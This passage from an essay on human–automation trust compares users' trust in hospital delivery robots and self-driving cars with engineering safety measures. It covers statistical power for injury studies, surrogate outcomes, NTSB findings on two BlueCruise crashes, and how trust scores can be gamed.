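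The delivery robot could cause similar disagreements. If a sample arrives too late to be useful, the nurse may consider the delivery a failure even if the robot logged it as a success. If the robot's scanner fails for a second in an empty corridor, the engineers have a serious fault to investigate, but no nurse notices. These disagreements also affect the counts of over-reliance and under-reliance, because somebody has to decide which of the robot's actions were correct.

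A robot's appearance can change users' trust without changing how well it works. Pagliarani and colleagues cite evidence that cute faces make robots seem more trustworthy and that people who have seen fictional robots expect more of real ones. In one study of caregiving, a single short encounter with a soft gripper significantly increased people's trust in robots. A soft surface can reduce the force of a collision, but it can't guarantee a safe force, and it doesn't affect whether the robot finds the right patient. Some of the confidence people had in the robot during the mock fire may have come from the words on its side.

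Finally, users may be judging the organisation that supports the robot. A nurse may trust a delivery robot during the day, when a technician can rescue it within minutes, but refuse to use it at night, when nobody can. The robot's failure rate might be the same at both times, but a failure at night has worse consequences. Her trust reflects this difference, which the engineers' figure leaves out.

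### What the public thinks of self-driving cars

Surveys show that public trust in a technology can differ widely from its safety record. The motoring organisation AAA regularly asks US drivers how they would feel about riding in a self-driving vehicle. In its 2025 survey, 61% said they would be afraid and 13% said they would trust it, compared with 66% and 9% the year before. The 2025 survey also found that 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

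Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, so people who are mainly afraid of being hurt in a crash probably undertrust its service in the cities where it operates. But the survey asked about self-driving vehicles in general, and other companies have no comparable public crash record. A driver who has never ridden in a self-driving car, and doesn't know which company's car would turn up, has some reason to be cautious. People may also be afraid of things a crash rate doesn't include, such as being stuck in a car with no driver to talk to.

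Fear of driverless cars can also change quickly. The share of drivers who said they were afraid rose from 55% in AAA's 2022 survey to 68% in 2023. Few of them can have ridden in one in that time, so news reports and general attitudes to technology probably explain more of the change than personal experience. Such surveys can help predict whether people will accept robotaxis or support laws that allow them, but they are poor evidence of whether the cars are safe.

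### What each measure is good for

Engineers' measures are the right ones for deciding whether a robot may operate in a particular place. If the delivery robot's stop function fails too often, the hospital should take it off the wards even if every nurse trusts it.

Measures of users' trust are more useful than engineers' assessments for predicting what people will do around the robot, although stated trust is only weakly related to use. For example, a hospital's safety plan may assume that a nurse will check the robot's drawer before giving a patient the medicine inside. If nurses overestimate how often the robot brings the right medicine, they may skip the check, and the hospital needs to know this before it relies on the plan. Counts of over-reliance are even more useful because they show whether nurses catch the robot's mistakes.

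The gap between the two measures can help a hospital decide what to change. Demonstrations may be enough if nurses underestimate a good robot, but nurses who overestimate a robot need to see where it fails. Pagliarani and colleagues suggest letting people experience a robot's limits in a first session before they use it unsupervised. Similarly, when users in Walker and colleagues' study asked for more information, they most often wanted to see what the car detected.

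Better calibration sometimes means less trust. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Helldin and colleagues (2013) in which some drivers of a simulated automated car saw a row of bars that showed how well the car could keep driving itself. These drivers took back control faster when they had to, although they spent less time looking at the road. They also trusted the car less than the other drivers did, so a company that measured success only by trust scores would have removed the display.

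A gap can also mean that the engineers are wrong. Nurses may know that visitors block a corridor every afternoon, or that one lift door closes too quickly for the robot. If they distrust the robot only on the affected route, the engineers should test it there before anyone tries to persuade the nurses to trust it more.

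## Testing trust metrics against accidents and injuries

A gap between nurses' trust and a robot's capability matters mainly because someone might get hurt. If a hospital wants to use trust scores to decide where its delivery robots may run, the scores need criterion validity, meaning that wards with worse scores later have more injuries. This is hard to show for any trust metric, whether it describes the nurses or the robot, because robots seldom injure anyone.

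### What an accident-free record can rule out

Suppose the hospital's robots have not injured anyone so far. They may be very safe, or the hospital may have been lucky. If injuries happen independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none depends on the exposure T, which is the hours, miles or tasks over which the hospital counts them:

chance of no injuries = e^(−rT)

To rule out a rate of r or more with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough exposure to bring this chance down to 5%:

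e^(−rT) = 0.05

rT = −ln(0.05) = 2.996

T ≈ 3 ÷ r

Ruling out a rate of one injury per 200,000 robot hours takes about 600,000 hours without an injury. Ten robots that each run 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years to reach that total. One year without an injury among those ten robots rules out only rates above about one injury per 6,700 hours.

The best-known use of this reasoning is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock of RAND, an American research institute. It calculates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3 divided by that rate is about 275 million miles. (Kalra and Paddock treat each mile as a separate trial, which gives almost the same answer at such a low rate.) A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles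 per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The result depends on the confidence level. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for components, which would reduce the distance to about 64 million miles. The result also assumes that nobody dies. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars. Waymo has now driven almost 275 million miles, but the calculation assumes that the cars stay the same throughout.

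Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them requires much less driving. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet has a lower rate. Paddock said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that even 10 million miles would not support statistical conclusions about safety and reliability. This is right for deaths, since 10 million miles without one rules out only rates above 27 times the human rate. It is too strong for injuries, because human drivers would have about eight reported injuries in that distance, and a fleet with none would clearly have a lower rate.

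*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares RAND's work with similar estimates from industry. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement on human drivers. Volvo estimated 5 billion miles for a 50% improvement, and Mobileye, which makes driving systems, estimated 30 billion miles for a 99.9% improvement. According to the paper, all three used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. The paper proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

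In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 discussion among safety engineers, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and warned against using such a calculation to conclude that a vehicle is acceptably safe. Another participant replied that the paper's conclusions agree with earlier work by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Both points can be right, because the calculation gives a minimum amount of evidence, and a fleet could reach that minimum on easy roads.

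### Comparing high and low scores

Testing a trust metric takes more data than checking a single injury rate, because researchers have to compare two rates. Suppose they divide hospitals into two groups by trust score and observe the same number of robot hours in each. The low-score group has one injury per 200,000 hours, and the high-score group has half that rate. The researchers want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level.

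They can work out the number of injuries they need as follows:

1. One rate is twice the other. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693, and researchers use the logarithm because chance affects it about equally in both directions.
2. If the low-score group has E injuries, the high-score group should have E/2. The standard error of the logarithm is then √(1/E + 2/E), or √(3/E).
3. Significance at the 5% level requires 1.96 standard errors, and 80% power requires another 0.84, for a total of 2.80.
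4. Therefore 0.693 = 2.80 × √(3/E), which gives E = 3 × (2.80 ÷ 0.693)², or about 49.

At one injury per 200,000 hours, 49 injuries take 9.8 million hours. The high-score group needs the same exposure and should have about 25 injuries. A thousand robots, each running 2,000 hours a year, would take almost ten years to supply both groups. If the difference between the groups is smaller, the study has to be much larger:

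| Injury rate in the high-score group, relative to the low-score group | Injuries needed in the low-score group | Hours needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20 | 4.1 million |
| One half | 49 | 9.8 million |
| Four fifths | 355 | 71 million |

The calculation assumes that injuries are independent. If most of the injuries happen in a few hospitals with narrow corridors, the researchers need even more data. Narrow corridors could also make nurses distrust the robots, so that low trust scores and injuries occur together even though neither causes the other. The scores might still help a hospital predict injuries, but raising them would not prevent injuries.

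### Near misses and other surrogate outcomes

Researchers can save time by counting a surrogate outcome, a frequent event that stands in for rare injuries. If near misses are 100 times as common as injuries and also differ by a factor of two between the groups, 98,000 hours per group are enough. A hundred robots could accumulate the hours for both groups in about a year.

Testing a trust metric against near misses instead of injuries works only if changes in near misses correspond to changes in injuries. A hospital could reduce near misses by making its robots stop whenever anyone comes within three metres. But the robots would then block the corridors, and more people might trip over them.

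Some evidence on surrogate outcomes comes from car crashes. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents, reviews several studies in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026). The report is about two Ford cars that hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph while driving in a hands-free mode called BlueCruise.

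Hard braking would have been a useless surrogate in these crashes because neither the drivers nor the cars braked before impact, so the count would have been zero in both cases. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian also gets a worse score than one that never detects the pedestrian, unless the second car hits someone.

Takeover quality also needs careful definition. Shortly before one of the Ford crashes, another driver swerved around the same stopped cars, lost control and hit the barriers at the side of the road. This response might have scored highly on reaction time alone. Researchers should therefore also record how close the car came to other objects and whether the driver kept control.

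Looking away from the road has more direct support as a surrogate. The NTSB describes a simulator experiment by Horrey and Wickens (2007) in which hazards appeared just after drivers looked back at the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond and had more collisions. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds and had none. But the drivers were steering manually, and the collisions were simulated.

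Researchers learn more from a simulated collision if they also record its speed. According to crash data cited by the NTSB, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at an impact speed of 74 mph but less than 1% at 39 mph. A display that made drivers brake slightly earlier might therefore prevent most serious injuries without reducing the number of collisions. These figures apply to people in cars, though, and a hospital would need different ones for a robot that hits a patient on foot.

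A plausible surrogate measure can fail to track crashes. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also cited by the NTSB, found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation did not have a lower crash rate than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Yet partial automation keeps a car centred in its lane, so it ought to improve any score based on lane position.

### What trust experiments can predict

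Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task* how they had 68 people monitor simulated drones with the help of an automated aid. Mistakes could cause the drones to crash. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM Environments* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation of the same experiment, reports that the aid was either always right or right 70% of the time. The unreliable versions leaned towards false alarms, towards misses or towards neither.

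False alarms are usually easier to notice than misses. Jackson and colleagues made the two equally noticeable and found that both reduced trust by a similar amount. People still followed more of the alerts from the aid that tended to miss hazards, and they were more willing to accept silence from the aid that tended to give false alarms.

Two operators could therefore give the same trust rating but risk different accidents. One might ignore a genuine alert after too many false alarms, while the other might respond to every alert but tire herself out watching for hazards the aid misses. Yamani also reports that trust helped explain the effect of the aid's mistakes on compliance but not on reliance. To predict accidents from a trust score, researchers would at least need to know which mistakes the machine makes.

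The experiment is far from showing that trust predicts injuries. Yamani calls its error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, and people may react differently to a robot that fails once a month. It also mainly measured trust and behaviour, and involved no real drone that could hit anyone.

Ranes and colleagues also measured performance in their experiment with US Army aviators, in which trust scores did not predict use of automation. They found that each additional 10% of time with the automation on was associated with a task score 1.06 points higher.

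The weak link between trust and use limits how well trust can predict accidents. Patton found an average correlation of 0.15 between trust and use. If use correlates with near misses at 0.30, and trust affects near misses only through use, then trust would correlate with near misses at only 0.045 (0.15 × 0.30). A study would need about 3,900 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small.

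Higher trust can also accompany worse takeovers. In Helldin and colleagues' experiment, the drivers who trusted the simulated car less took back control faster. But the display they saw may have caused both the lower trust and the faster takeovers, since it also told them when to get ready. A better test would give two groups different introductions to the same car, so that one group trusted it more, and then give both groups the same warnings and hazards.

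### Trust data from a fatal crash

Little evidence about trust may be available after an accident, as the NTSB's investigation of a crash in San Antonio, Texas, shows. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary Honda on a motorway at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver. Ford's BlueCruise system was steering and controlling the speed, but the Ford's driver was supposed to keep watching the road. The NTSB concluded that overreliance on the automation led the driver to become distracted, probably by the navigation screen.

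| Question | What investigators had | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Where was the driver looking? | Gaze data for the last five seconds, and two earlier alerts to look at the road | A continuous record of gaze before that |
| Was he using a phone? | Records for one phone | Records for a second phone |
| What had the car detected? | A record that emergency braking was on but the car did not request it | Sensor readings from the BlueCruise module, which saved nothing about the crash |
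| What did he think of BlueCruise? | His statements to the police and Ford | An interview of their own, or a trust rating from before the crash |

In the five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 second, and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds in between. Twenty-nine seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash, the car had told him to look at the road. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. According to Ford's notes, he said he was "definitely paying attention to the road", so a questionnaire after the crash might have been of little use.

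The NTSB inferred overreliance from the driver's glances, the alerts and evidence that he understood the system's limits. The inference is reasonable under the NTSB's definition of overreliance, which includes using automation without properly monitoring it. But the definition describes behaviour, and the driver's attitude remains uncertain. He may have trusted BlueCruise too much, or he may have been so intent on finding a charging station that he hardly thought about the system. People also look at navigation screens when they drive manually.

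The NTSB cites studies in which drivers looked away for longer when using partial automation, which makes its explanation more plausible. Investigators would have needed to compare this driver's glances with and without BlueCruise on similar roads to test whether the explanation applied to him.

The other crash, in Philadelphia a week later, is even harder to attribute to trust. The driver hit two stopped cars at about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, killing two people. The NTSB named overreliance as one cause, but also estimated that her blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit and thought she was probably using her phone. Recording this crash simply as a case of overtrust would overstate the role of trust.

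Neither investigation could show how much overreliance raises the risk of a crash, because that would require similar data from drivers who looked away just as often but did not crash.

### Why more accident data may not be enough

People who trust a robot more may use it more, which gives it more chances to injure somebody. Suppose low-trust hospitals run their robots for 1 million hours and have five injuries, while high-trust hospitals run theirs for 4 million hours and have ten. The high-trust hospitals have twice as many injuries but half the injury rate. Researchers should report both figures, because the rate helps readers compare the robots' safety per hour and the total shows how many people were hurt.

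Harm may also rise at both ends of the trust scale. Ranes and colleagues note that people who trust automation too much may lose track of what it is doing, while the extra checking by people who trust it too little may lead to mistakes elsewhere. In this invented example, the lowest- and highest-scoring wards have the most near misses:

| Ward | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
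| Near misses per 1,000 hours | 9 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 9 |

Trust is closely related to near misses, but the linear correlation between them is exactly zero. Researchers could instead fit a curve or use the size of each ward's calibration gap. A curve fitted to data from one robot might not fit data from a better robot.

Software updates create another problem because they change the robot during the study. A ten-year study of a robot updated monthly covers about 120 versions. If an update reduces falls but also changes how the robot approaches people, both its injury rate and nurses' trust may change. Even investigations of single crashes can lag behind the software. The NTSB's report, published two years after the crashes, describes version 1.0 of BlueCruise.

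Accident records are also often incomplete. US manufacturers must report certain crashes that occur while partial automation is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 incidents, about 85% of the total, while Ford reported 35 and nine manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla learned of 83% of its incidents from data its cars transmitted. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB contacted the company. Comparing drivers' trust in each brand with its reported crash count would therefore partly measure how well each company detects crashes.

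In a hospital, trust could affect which accidents staff report. A nurse who distrusts a robot may report every trolley it scrapes, while a colleague who trusts one may not bother. Low trust would then seem to predict accidents even if the robots were equally safe. Automatic contact logs would help, provided the robot detects the contact.

### When a score becomes a target

A score can also lose its value once people have a reason to improve it. Ford's driver monitor treated a driver as distracted after five seconds of looking away from the road, but a 0.2-second glance back reset the timer. It classified the San Antonio driver as attentive in the five seconds before the crash, although he looked at the road for only one second.

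In Philadelphia, the monitor recorded that the driver was looking ahead, but a picture from its camera showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel. When investigators had a stand-in look at a phone held in the same place, the monitor classified this as looking through the windscreen. The NTSB thinks the driver probably held her phone this way to avoid alerts, which would have improved her attention score without making her more attentive.

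Better measures can make this harder. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, requires monitors to detect when a driver looks away from the road for a total of ten seconds within a 30-second period. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. Under this rule, the San Antonio driver would have triggered a warning unless he looked at the road for two seconds between his longer glances. Euro NCAP also requires monitors to detect a phone held near the top of the wheel.

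Trust questionnaires are even easier to influence. If a hospital allows robots only on wards with an average score of at least 5, a manager who wants one can encourage nurses to give high ratings. A manufacturer whose payment depends on the score may give the robot a friendlier voice before fixing its brakes. Researchers should therefore collect ratings confidentially and keep them separate from decisions about staff or payments, at least while testing whether the ratings predict harm.

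### Studies that could work

Simulator experiments are the quickest place to start. Researchers could measure people's trust, expose everyone to the same simulated hazard, and record collisions and impact speeds. If 40% of people with high trust crashed, compared with 20% of people whose trust matched the machine's ability, a study with about 80 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. People may take more risks when they know nobody can be hurt, so a positive result would justify a larger study in real workplaces, but not immediate use of the score.

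A hospital trial could then test whether improving calibration reduces near misses. Researchers could randomly choose which wards receive training on where the robot fails, then compare near misses per robot hour. They should assign whole wards rather than individual robots, because experience with one machine can change trust in another. In Jackson (2026), *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, people who monitored an unreliable drone also trusted and used a perfectly reliable one less. All wards should get the same software version at the same time. If the training reduced near misses without changing the trust score, the hospital should keep the training but doubt the score.

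Injuries are better suited to a case-control study, which starts with the accidents and works backwards. For each injury, researchers would choose four uneventful moments with the same kind of robot, in similar corridors and at similar times of day, and compare the trust ratings of the people involved. If half of all robot hours involve people with high scores, and these people have half the injury rate of the others, about 90 injuries and 360 comparison moments would be enough. Researchers would need detailed data for only these 450 moments, but at these rates it would still take about 24 million hours of robot operation to produce 90 injuries, so many hospitals would have to share their records.

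Trust ratings have to be collected before an accident, because being hurt by a robot is likely to change someone's opinion of it. Hospitals could collect them by asking people one question after a random sample of robot deliveries. They could also log whether people checked the robot or took over from it.

For cars, investigators could compare a driver's glances just before a crash with the same driver's glances earlier in the journey, which would rule out lasting differences between drivers. This would require longer recordings than the five seconds available in San Antonio. In 2024 the US extended the required recording time for basic crash data from 5 to 20 seconds, but did not add data on partial automation. European rules require 30 seconds of data on the activity of safety systems. The NTSB wants US cars to record driver alerts and whether partial automation was on, which would make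 such comparisons easier.

Whichever design they choose, researchers should fix the scoring rule and the expected result in advance, then test both on hospitals or drivers whose data they did not use to develop the score. They should also compare the trust score's predictions with predictions from simpler information, such as the robot's failure rate, corridor width and the number of staff on duty. If the simpler information predicts near misses just as well, the hospital doesn't need the trust score to decide where its robots may run.
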